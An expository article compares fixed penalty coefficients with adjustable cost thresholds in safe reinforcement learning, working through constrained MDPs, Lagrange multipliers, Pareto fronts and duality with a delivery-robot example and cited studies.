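# Adjustable safety thresholds versus fixed penalties in reward design

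## Rewards, costs, penalties and thresholds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers compute from the agent's behaviour, and reward design means deciding how to compute it. This gets harder when the designers care about more than the task. For example, a delivery robot should bring parcels to people's doors without hitting pedestrians, parked bicycles or walls.

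Designers usually handle the collisions in one of two ways. They can subtract a penalty, fixed before training, from the reward for each collision. Or they can leave the reward alone, count collisions separately, and set a limit on how many they will accept. Both methods make the robot give up some speed to be more careful, and on some problems they produce the same behavior. But the first requires the designer to decide how much reward to subtract per collision, and the second requires a limit on collisions, so the choice between them depends largely on which number the designer knows.

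### What the agent maximises

At each time step the robot is in some *state*. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives location, speed and direction as typical parts of a state, and a pavement robot's state would also include whatever its sensors detect nearby. The robot takes an *action*, such as accelerating or braking, and enters a new state that depends partly on chance, since a pedestrian may step out. It also receives a *reward*, such as 1 when it delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise.

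The *policy*, written π, is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. It assigns a probability to each action available in each state, and today it is usually a neural network. Training changes the policy. When training ends, engineers load the policy onto the robot, normally without the reward function.

What training tries to raise is the *return*, the total reward over a run. Chance plays a part in every run, so the quantity of interest is the expected return:

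J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Here E is the average over everything random, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as determining the present value of future rewards. With γ = 0.99, a parcel delivered 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 times as much as one delivered now. Many experiments add up the rewards without discounting over an *episode*, a run of fixed length.

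The *cost* c records collisions separately from the reward r. It is 1 at any step where the robot touches something it shouldn't and 0 at every other step. Its expected total, J_c(π), has the same formula as the return, with c in place of r. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to J_c, so a limit on discounted cost is not a limit on the number of collisions. Undiscounted totals are easier to interpret. An expected undiscounted cost of 20 means 20 unsafe steps per episode, on average.

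### The two designs side by side

Under a **fixed penalty**, the designer picks a constant penalty coefficient λ and trains the policy to maximise the expected total of r − λc.

Under a **threshold**, the designer picks a limit d and trains the policy to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

With λ = 10, one collision cancels the reward from ten parcels. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the expected total is J_r − λJ_c, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that any such weighted sum splits this way. A large part of the fixed penalty's appeal is that it leaves an ordinary problem with a single reward, so any standard training algorithm will run on it unchanged.

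OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, illustrates the difference between fixed penalties and safety thresholds with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate. The fine is then a Lagrange multiplier, a coefficient that the optimisation adjusts, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

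The numbers that the designer supplies have different units. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a threshold has the same units as the requirement, such as collisions per episode. A penalty coefficient is in parcels per collision, because it sets how many parcels offset one collision. Adding the threshold to a fixed penalty, by penalizing J_c − d instead of J_c, does not change which policy is best. The objective becomes J_r − λJ_c + λd, and λd is the same for every policy.

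The threshold design is based on the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward and a starting distribution. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). In its engineering examples, a single controller has to keep delays and losses low and throughput high, and it minimises one cost while keeping the others within bounds. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (1991) had earlier examined how the best achievable cost and the best policy change with the problem's parameters.

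A policy that meets the threshold is called *feasible*, and so is a threshold that at least one policy can meet. A given threshold may not be feasible. For example, if a city requires a robot to make zero contact on a crowded pavement, parking the robot may be the only way to comply.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the constrained formulation as the standard for safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. They designed the environments to supply the cost function but not the threshold, because they think the human designer should choose it. In their experiments, they used episodes of 1,000 steps and a threshold of d = 25, which allows one unsafe step in forty on average.

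### The Pareto front

Suppose the delivery robot can learn only four driving styles, with these made-up results per episode:

| Style | Expected reward | Expected cost | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 5 | 58.5 | 55 | 50 |
| Moderate | 80 | 20 | 74 | 60 | 40 |
| Fast | 95 | 50 | 80 | 45 | −5 |
| Clumsy | 70 | 40 | 58 | 30 | −10 |

There is no reason to choose the clumsy style, because the moderate one earns more reward and collides less. The choice among the other three depends on preference, because moving from one to another gains reward only by accepting more collisions. Their outcomes make up the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

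Each policy can be plotted as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Better policies lie towards the upper left, and the Pareto front is the upper-left edge of the cloud of points. A threshold is a vertical line at d, and the designer wants the highest point on or to the left of it. With d = 25, that is the moderate style. A fixed penalty corresponds to a line of slope λ that slides towards the upper left until it reaches the last point, which is the policy the penalty selects. This is the fast style at λ = 0.3, the moderate style at λ = 1 and the cautious style at λ = 2.

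The same tension appears in real environments. Across 18 Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues compared a standard algorithm that ignores costs with a version that adjusts its penalty to meet the threshold. The adjusted version reduced the cost above the limit to under 3 per cent of the standard algorithm's, but earned only 24 per cent of its reward. The safety limit does not account for all of that loss. On the suite's four-legged robot, the adjusted version earned essentially nothing, which Ray and colleagues attributed to the algorithms' difficulty in learning to walk safely at all. Experiments measure the agents that training produced, and these can fall well short of the Pareto front.

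### Charging only for the excess

The word "penalty" covers a second design, and confusing it with the fixed penalty causes trouble. Here the designer does state a threshold, and the training objective charges only for cost beyond it:

J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − d)

There is no penalty within the limit. In the table, with d = 25, the moderate style keeps its full reward of 80 and the fast style scores 95 − 25κ, so any κ above 0.6, even 1,000, selects the moderate style. With a fixed penalty, by contrast, the cautious style scores highest once λ exceeds 1.33, and the robot gives up 20 units of reward to avoid 15 collisions that the designer was willing to accept.

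Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) built a training algorithm on this idea in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, for the optimisation problem solved at each update, the excess charge and the hard constraint have the same solutions once κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that if the charge grows with the square of the excess, exact agreement typically requires κ to go to infinity. Even when the charge grows in proportion to the excess, a designer can't write it into the reward for a single step, because whether a given collision falls within the allowance depends on the policy's average over many episodes. The algorithm has to keep estimating J_c and comparing it with d.

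Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, but they exempt methods that penalise only violations. They count these methods as proper ways of solving the constrained problem.

Whether an agent should stop improving once it is within the limit may depend on what is being limited. Ray and colleagues think that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which further reduction no longer makes a system usefully safer. That is plausible for a noise limit or a following distance, but less so for knocking into pedestrians, where 5 collisions are better than 20 whatever the limit is. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit quantities that are soft preferences. Some designs fall between thresholds and penalties. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that a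 safety bonus can outweigh the task reward if it keeps growing as the agent moves further inside the limit, so that the agent never reaches its goal. The paper proposes a curve that gives a small bonus for a safety margin and then flattens out.

### Limits on the average, on the odds and on every step

The condition J_c ≤ d limits only the average cost, not how that cost is spread across episodes. For example, two robots on 1,000-step episodes could both have an expected cost of 25. One brushes against something in 25 steps of every episode, while the other has 39 clean episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth jammed against a shop window. Both satisfy the condition at d = 25. If they deliver the same number of parcels, they also score equally under any fixed penalty, because J_r − λJ_c depends on cost only through its average.

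A limit on *probability* does distinguish the two robots. It has the form P(total cost ≥ C) ≤ δ, for instance at most a 1 per cent chance of 100 or more unsafe steps in an episode. The robot that brushes against things meets this limit because it never gets near 100. The robot at the shop window fails because it reaches 100 or more in 2.5 per cent of its episodes.

The strictest threshold is a limit on *every single step*, with no averaging over time or random outcomes. Both robots fail a rule that forbids all contact. Such limits suit quantities with a natural ceiling, especially speed. The ceiling can change, and Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that varies during a drive. These limits can be hard to check. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes constraints that a computer can evaluate with a formula from constraints on systems too complex for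 a formula, where the agent must first learn to judge whether an action is acceptable in a given state.

A designer can limit the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, because the chance is never greater than the expected number. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.01, for example, keeps the chance at or below 1 per cent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the tolerated probability, δ, into the cost. For an episode with steps 0 to T, each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1), each safe state costs −δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. This guarantee holds exactly without discounting, but with discounting the true probability can exceed δ by an amount that vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

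The averaging method is safe, because any policy that meets its limit on expected cost also meets the limit on the chance of trouble. The reverse does not always hold, so the method also rejects some good policies. For example, a robot that gets stuck for 100 steps in one episode out of 200 has a 0.5 per cent chance of trouble, well within a 1 per cent limit, but its expected cost is 0.5, fifty times the 0.01 that the method allows.

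Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations of safety constraints. They find that limiting expected cumulative cost is among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward. They also note that stricter formulations usually achieve more safety but less reward. When researchers write "threshold" without qualification, they mostly mean a limit on the average cumulative cost.

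### Two meanings of "adjustable"

Calling a threshold adjustable may mean that people can easily rewrite the requirement, or that a robot already on the street will change its behaviour when they do.

A city can lower its limit from 25 unsafe steps per episode to 10 by changing one number, and everyone can see what changed. But the new limit doesn't affect a robot that is already deployed. In the usual procedure, which OpenAI describes with its car example, the threshold d is used only during training, where it determines how high the penalty goes. The finished policy takes in the robot's state and outputs an action, and d is not one of its inputs. A robot that settled on the moderate style under the old limit still averages 20 unsafe steps per episode, twice what the city now allows, until someone retrains or replaces it.

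Changing λ in a fixed penalty without changing the policy would achieve just as little. Whether behaviour changes with the number depends on how engineers built and trained the policy, and choosing a threshold over a penalty does not settle this. The direction of the change also matters. If the city had raised its limit to 60, the moderate robot would still comply, and the only loss would be the 15 units of reward that the fast style could now earn.

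Although Ray and colleagues advocated thresholds, they listed as an open problem how quickly an agent adapts when it moves from the environment it learned in to one with the same task but different safety requirements. They paired this with the reverse case, in which the task changes but the safety requirements stay the same, and the agent may forget how to meet them while it learns the new task.

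## Choosing the size of a fixed penalty

Choosing the coefficient λ was easy for the four driving styles because the table listed how much reward each style would earn and how often it would collide. A real designer has no such table. They may know that the city accepts 25 unsafe steps per episode, but they have to guess how many parcels' worth of reward to subtract for each collision so that the trained robot ends up near that figure.

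### Working backwards from the requirement

Ray and colleagues object that there is no invertible map between a safety specification and the correct coefficient that a designer can check before running the learning algorithm. To find the λ that gives 25 collisions, the designer has to pick a value, train a policy, count the collisions, and repeat until the count is right. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything.

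The right coefficient is the Lagrange multiplier at the threshold. It equals the slope of the Pareto front there, which is the extra reward available per extra unit of allowed cost. But to know the slope, the designer has to know the best policies just above and below the limit, and finding good policies is the purpose of training. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) cites an earlier paper's remark that finding this multiplier can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

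Guessing the penalty λ works badly, partly because of the mismatch of units that Ramirez and colleagues point out. A city council can debate whether 25 unsafe steps per episode are too many, but it has no basis for debating whether λ = 0.8 is too low.

Changing the coefficient λ also has uneven effects. In the table of driving styles, the moderate style scores highest for every λ between 0.5 and about 1.33. Raising λ from 0.6 to 1.3 changes nothing, while raising it from 1.3 to 1.4 cuts collisions from 20 to 5 per episode. A long straight stretch of the Pareto front causes a larger jump, because the best policy moves from one end of the stretch to the other once λ passes its slope. Spoor and colleagues measured a roughly constant slope on one of their eight simulated tasks, in which a robot has to reach buttons.

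The scale of the reward matters too. If the delivery company counts each parcel as 10 units of reward instead of 1, λ = 1 selects the fast style, with 50 collisions, even though the safety term hasn't changed. Rescaling the cost has a similar effect. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent has to explore widely while avoiding holes. When the experimenters lowered the cost assigned to a hole, they needed a larger coefficient to get similar results.

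For the same reason, a coefficient that works on one task may fail on the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of coefficients from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest coefficient up to which agents kept more than 75 per cent of the reward they earned without a penalty was 1 in a small navigation puzzle, 10 for a simulated car and a two-legged runner, and 30 for two other robots.

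With several requirements, the designer has to set the coefficients jointly. Trying five values for each of five penalties would take 3,125 training runs, and tuning the penalties one at a time can mislead. *RLNVR* (2025), a method for training language models, penalised repetition, empty answers, copying the prompt and other faults. Each penalty was modest, but several could apply to the same answer, and together they outweighed the reward. The model learned to echo familiar text because that was safest, and the penalties had to be cut by more than half.

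Ray and colleagues' second objection applies even to a perfectly chosen coefficient. The coefficient determines which policy is best at the end of training, but it doesn't keep the agent within the limit while it is still learning. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal for a robot that learns on a real pavement.

### How searches for a coefficient have gone

Two older experiments show how suddenly behaviour can change with λ. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot on a task called Ant-Circle. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region was smaller than the circle, and leaving it incurred a cost. They compared their constrained training method with fixed penalties at λ = 1, 5 and 50. With λ = 1, the robot maximised reward and ran up very high costs. With λ = 5, it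 minimised cost and never learned to earn any reward. Achiam and colleagues tried nothing between 1 and 5, so a usable value may exist there, but their results show that a designer can guess too low and then too high with values only a factor of five apart.

The second experiment used SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which agents can disrupt patterns unrelated to their task. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes sweeps of the penalty for these side effects. In the pattern-removal task, the coefficient made little difference as long as it was small. Above about 0.35, the agents' performance dropped quickly, and their side effects soon fell to near zero because they had stopped attempting the task. No coefficient gave a good compromise, since safety improved only after performance had fallen.

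Agents did poorly on the other two SafeLife tasks, pattern creation and navigation. In pattern creation, agents could get a moderately high reward or low side effects, but not both. Every agent in the sweep had a worse combined score for reward and side effects than an agent that took no actions. In navigation, larger penalties reduced side effects, but no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. A better coefficient would probably not have helped in navigation, because the agents had not learned to tell the two kinds of pattern apart.

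Ramirez and colleagues measured how much work it takes to find a suitable coefficient when changing it has a predictable effect. They replicated an earlier experiment on a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits, in which at most 50 per cent of the network's weights could be active. The penalty was a coefficient times the fraction of active weights. They started with one coefficient that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the fraction of active weights was within one percentage point of the target.

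| Training run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven full training runs, which is good evidence that tuning the coefficient is laborious. The table also shows that the coefficient's effect was uneven. The first thirtyfold increase, from 0.001 to 0.0316, reduced the share of active weights by about 16 percentage points, and the next reduced it by about 43. Ramirez and colleagues add that overshooting the target hurts performance, but their own figures are weak evidence for this, since accuracy on the training data stayed between 99.96 and 100 per cent in all seven runs.

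Seven runs is also close to a best case. The share of active weights fell steadily as the coefficient rose, so the experimenters could tell from each run whether to raise or lower the coefficient next. In another of their tests, none of the 20 coefficients they tried met the target.

Reinforcement learning adds a lot of noise. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight standard safety tasks with 25 fixed values of the penalty coefficient λ, from 0.1 to 10. They repeated each run with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training. They also rescaled the training signals so that reward and cost would have equal influence at λ = 1, which should remove the simplest kind of dependence on scale. The best coefficient still varied strongly with the task and the cost limit.

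They then used the sweep to pick a coefficient for each of two cost limits per task, and trained new agents with it. The average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases and fell far below it in others. With a limit of 25, agents on a circling task averaged a cost of 4.75. On a four-legged running task with the same limit, the average cost was 0.5, and the average return was below zero. Spoor and colleagues attributed one of the larger misses to the smoothing they applied to the measured curves, and multipliers adjusted during training also missed some of the limits. Still, few designers have the computing resources for a search this thorough. Each run took about 23 processor-core hours, and the sweep took some 5,750 core-hours per task.

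The usable range can be narrow in language-model training as well. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a chatbot to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy, rewarding it for nine therapeutic skills and subtracting a penalty for safety violations, such as mishandling a crisis. With no penalty, the violation rate after training was 0.43, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.38. With λ = 0.1, the rate was 0.13, and the skill scores were a little higher too. With λ = 0.2 or 1, the total reward often turned negative early on and training became unstable. Testing four values was enough to find a workable coefficient, which supports Ramirez and colleagues' concession that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result. But *TherapyGym* chose 0.1 by looking at the outcomes. If a regulator had required a rate of 0.05, the sweep would not have shown which coefficient to use.

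### When any large penalty will do

In one important case, the designer doesn't need to find an exact coefficient, because any sufficiently large one works. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers systems that must never enter a set of failure states. For example, a delivery robot working beside a canal must never fall in.

A robot that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failure, for example if it is rolling towards the edge too fast to stop. Massiani and colleagues call the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever the *viability kernel*. They prove that there is a finite number λ* such that, for every penalty above λ*, every policy that maximises the penalised reward avoids failure from all states in the kernel and earns as much reward as any policy that never fails.

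The proof compares the best that a doomed robot can do with the worst that a safe one can. Suppose a doomed robot always fails within T steps and earns at most R per step until then. Its expected total is then at most

R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − λγ^T

The first term is the most reward the agent can collect before it fails, and the second is the penalty, discounted because failure may come as late as step T. The first term is finite and the second grows with λ, so a large enough λ makes every doomed state worth less than every safe one. An optimal policy then never leaves the kernel. Since it never incurs the penalty, raising λ from 100 to a million doesn't change its score.

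This is a strong answer to the "no invertible map" argument where the limit is zero. The designer needs only an upper bound on λ*, for which Massiani and colleagues give a formula:

λ* = [ R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + Δ/γ − V ] / γ^T

V is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. Δ is the highest reward for an action that leaves the kernel or is taken outside it, minus the lowest reward for an action that enters the kernel or stays in it. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and a doomed robot fails within 20 steps, any penalty above about 82 is large enough. If failure can take 50 steps, the figure rises to about 2,150, because discounting reduces a penalty that far in the future to almost nothing.

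The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward function. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the target position and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero worked. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height regardless of its speed, the penalty had to be 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, it had to be 136.

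The theorem requires that rewards are bounded, that the robot starts in the kernel, and that there is a single upper limit T on how long the robot can delay failure once it is unavoidable. The last condition excludes many standard models of smooth motion. For example, a ball released ever closer to the top of a hill takes ever longer to roll off, so no single T covers every starting point. The dynamics must also be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to random disturbances as long as some policy can avoid failure whatever happens. There may be no such policy on a crowded pavement, where a child may run into the robot. When none exists, they recommend considering a limit on risk, and expect that penalising failures would make the resulting policies worse.

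The result does not hold for a non-zero budget. A policy that uses its allowance of unsafe steps incurs the penalty for each one, so a large enough λ favours a more cautious policy, as it did with the cautious driving style. Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which an agent can either stay safe for no reward or take a reward and then fail. The risk budget allows it to choose failure 10 per cent of the time. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two choices scores the same, so the penalty does not steer training towards the permitted 10 per cent.

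The theorem doesn't settle how well an agent will learn, either. It describes optimal policies, and Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration or numerical trouble. The Ant-Circle robots that never earned anything and the unstable training of the therapy chatbot are examples of what can go wrong. The proof also relies on lowering the value of doomed states without affecting the value of safe ones. A neural network estimates both with the same parameters, so changing one can change the other. Massiani and colleagues write that it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for neural-network policies.

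### Tuning the weights automatically

Several recent methods spare the designer from searching for a coefficient by hand. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), training for a walking robot starts with all the weight on the task reward. As the robot approaches a stated safety threshold, the training procedure shifts weight to the penalties, until only the penalties count near the threshold. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training procedure adjusts the coefficient to steer the estimated cost towards a target level, much like the fine in OpenAI's car example. Both methods depend on the designer supplying a threshold instead.

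A designer can also tune the penalty automatically without a safety threshold, by deciding how much reward to give up. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses a rule of this kind to choose a fixed coefficient for comparison, taking the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the reward. The designer does not have to choose λ by judgement, but the rule does not limit how many violations remain.

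Language models can also do the search. In *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to design rewards for simulated vehicles that collect data from sensors. The vehicles had to avoid collisions and stay within a border, serve the sensors on time, and save energy. The model wrote one reward term per requirement and proposed five sets of weights. After each round of training, it received a summary of the results and proposed five new sets.

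The model needed 0.4 further rounds on average to meet the requirements when it started from its own first proposals, and 5.2 when the experimenters made the weight on energy use 500 times too large. The model detected that the vehicles were saving energy at the expense of everything else and changed the weight in large steps at first and smaller ones later. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, needed 8.6 rounds. The team presented the same results again in *ERFSL* (2026).

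These averages come from five repetitions on a single task, and the requirements were explicit numbers, such as zero collisions, which gave the model a clear point at which to stop. Each round tested five sets of weights, so 5.2 rounds took about 26 training runs. Today's much stronger models might need fewer, but finding out what a set of weights does would still require training a policy.

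## Requirements that no fixed penalty can express

Finding a good penalty coefficient can take thousands of core-hours, and for some limits, training with even the best coefficient won't reliably produce the best policy within the limit. The reasons lie in the shape of the trade-off between reward and cost, and they are easiest to see if the delivery robot may switch between its driving styles.

### The price of a limit

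With a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, the best of the four styles was the moderate one, with a reward of 80 and 20 unsafe steps. An operator can use the remaining 5 steps by picking the style at random before each episode. If the robot drives moderately with probability 5/6 and fast with probability 1/6, its expected number of unsafe steps is exactly 25 and its expected reward is 82.5.

The *Lagrangian* combines the reward and the limit in one formula:

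L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

This is the fixed-penalty objective plus the constant λd. When a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least the reward J_r. For any λ of zero or more, the highest value of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any compliant policy. For the delivery robot, the fast style has the highest L at λ = 0.4, which gives a bound of 85, and the moderate style has the highest L at λ = 0.6, which gives a bound of 83. The lowest bound is 82.5, at λ = 0.5.

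Mathematicians call the search for the lowest bound the *dual problem*, and write the λ that solves it as λ*. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the limit. The random mixture of styles earns 82.5, which equals the lowest bound, so the gap is zero. If the operator had to stick to one style, the best reward would be 80 and the gap would be 2.5.

When the gap is zero, λ* also measures how much the robot's reward changes when the limit moves by one unsafe step. Loosening the limit from 25 to 26 lets the robot drive fast slightly more often and earn another 0.5 units of reward, and tightening it to 24 reduces the reward by 0.5. The value of λ* depends on where the limit is. It is about 1.33 between 5 and 20 unsafe steps, because the robot has to mix the cautious and moderate styles there, and zero above 50, because the fast style already complies.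 A city considering a slightly tighter limit can use λ* to work out how many deliveries it would lose.

### When the right coefficient works

Ramirez and colleagues state conditions under which a fixed penalty is justified. Suppose the designer wants to minimise f(x) while keeping g(x) at or below ε. Both functions must be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. The set of x values the designer can choose from must also be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the best x that meets the limit on g lies inside this set, not on its edge, and has a Lagrange multiplier λ*, then it is also one of the minimisers of f(x) + λ*g(x).

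For example, suppose we want to minimise f(x) = (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1, where the slope of f is −4, so λ* = 4. The penalised function (x − 3)² + 4x also has its minimum at x = 1, so a designer who knew λ* could use this fixed penalty instead of the limit.

The constrained solution may not be the only minimiser, though. If f(x) = −x, with the same limit and x anywhere from 0 to 2, then λ* = 1 and the penalised function is −x + x, which is zero everywhere. The right answer, x = 1, is a minimiser, but so is x = 2, which breaks the limit. Ramirez and colleagues note that the constrained solution is the only minimiser if f is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

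A fixed penalty can fail in two ways even with the best possible coefficient. If the problem isn't convex, the right answer may not be an optimum of the penalised objective. If the problem is convex but its trade-off curve has straight segments, the right answer may get the same score as wrong ones.

### A trade-off that curves the wrong way

Ramirez and colleagues show the non-convex failure with an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. As x increases over this range, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that satisfies the constraint, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, this gives x ≈ 0.64 and cos x = 0.8.

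The multiplier at this point is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.75, and it still gives the rate at which the lowest achievable cosine rises as ε is tightened. Tightening ε from 0.60 to 0.59 raises that cosine from 0.8 to about 0.807, close to the expected increase of 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075.

It doesn't work as a penalty. The penalised function is cos x + c sin x, which equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Between those points its graph arches above the straight line joining them, so the minimum is always at an end:

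- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the limit is broken.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x = 0 and the objective has its worst possible value.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No coefficient gives arcsin ε. If c is set to the multiplier, 0.75, the penalised function has its *maximum* at arcsin 0.6, so an optimiser with the theoretically correct coefficient would move away from the correct answer.

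The failure can be seen by plotting sin x on the horizontal axis and cos x on the vertical one. The available outcomes form a quarter circle, with better outcomes towards the lower left. Using a fixed penalty is like sliding a straight line towards the lower left, and because the curve bulges towards the upper right, the line last touches it at one of its ends. Ramirez and colleagues show that, in general, a fixed penalty can reach only the parts of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, while a limit can pick out any point on the curve. Checking for a bulge near the limit is circular, as is finding the right coefficient, because both require knowing the curve there. With enough damping, a method that adjusts the coefficient during training found arcsin ε at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tested.

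Choosing x at random would change the example. Picking x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, half the cosine at x = arcsin 0.6. Whether this is allowed depends on what the limit means. A limit on *expected* cost permits such averaging, but an engineer can't meet a phone's memory limit by installing an oversized model on some phones and a tiny one on the rest.

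### A limit that calls for a coin toss

Allowing random choice removes the bulge but not the problem of ties. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0 and scores 0 on safety, or move right, which earns 1 but scores −1 on safety. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 and scores 1 on safety. The average safety score must be at least 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

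Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8. If it moves from there with probability q, its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.8q and its expected safety score is 0.2 − 0.8q. The limit therefore caps q at 0.25, so the best policy stays there with probability 0.75.

| Policy on the left | Expected reward | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | −0.6 |
| Stay with probability 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 |
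| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A fixed penalty replaces the limit with a single score, reward plus λ times safety. Moving from the left adds 1 − λ to the score and staying adds nothing. The agent therefore always moves and breaks the limit if λ is below 1, and always stays and earns half of what it could if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores 0.4, including the three in the table. The best policy is then among the optima, but the penalty doesn't steer training towards it, as in Massiani and colleagues' example with a 10 per cent risk budget.

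A different reward function wouldn't help, because any reward that depends only on the state and action makes moving better than staying, worse, or equally good, and none of these cases singles out a probability of 0.75. Szepesvári argues more generally that a problem with one reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is inferior in the constrained problem, then no single reward on the same states and actions has the constrained solution as its only optimum. He uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough.

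Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. But a player who always plays rock will lose once the opponent adapts. Similarly, always moving is optimal while λ stays at 1, but not if λ rises in response to the broken limit.

The correct probability also depends on how often the agent starts on the left. If it starts there 90 per cent of the time, it should stay with probability 0.89. If it starts there half the time or less, it can always move. Runs that start on the right are safer than required, so the agent can take more risk when it starts on the left. In an ordinary problem with one reward, some policy is best for every starting distribution, so the agent's choice on the left need not depend on how often other runs start on the right.

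### Equal values, different policies

These failures appear to contradict a well-known theorem. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the best reward achievable within the limits equals the lowest Lagrangian bound. They add that fixed penalties and limits trace the same Pareto front.

The theorem covers limits on expected discounted totals that share a discount factor. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that the agent may use any randomised policy. It also requires *Slater's condition*, which is that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. No policy can have fewer than zero collisions, so the theorem does not cover a limit of zero collisions.

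The proof describes each policy by its *occupation measure*, the share of discounted time it spends on each action in each state. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each share times the corresponding reward, divided by 1 − γ, and its expected cost has the same form. The average of two policies' occupation measures also belongs to some policy, which Szepesvári constructs by choosing each action in each state in proportion to its averaged share. So every outcome on the straight line between two achievable outcomes is also achievable, and the best achievable trade-off curve never bends inward. Expected reward and cost are complicated functions of the policy, but the problem is linear in terms of occupation measures, and therefore convex.

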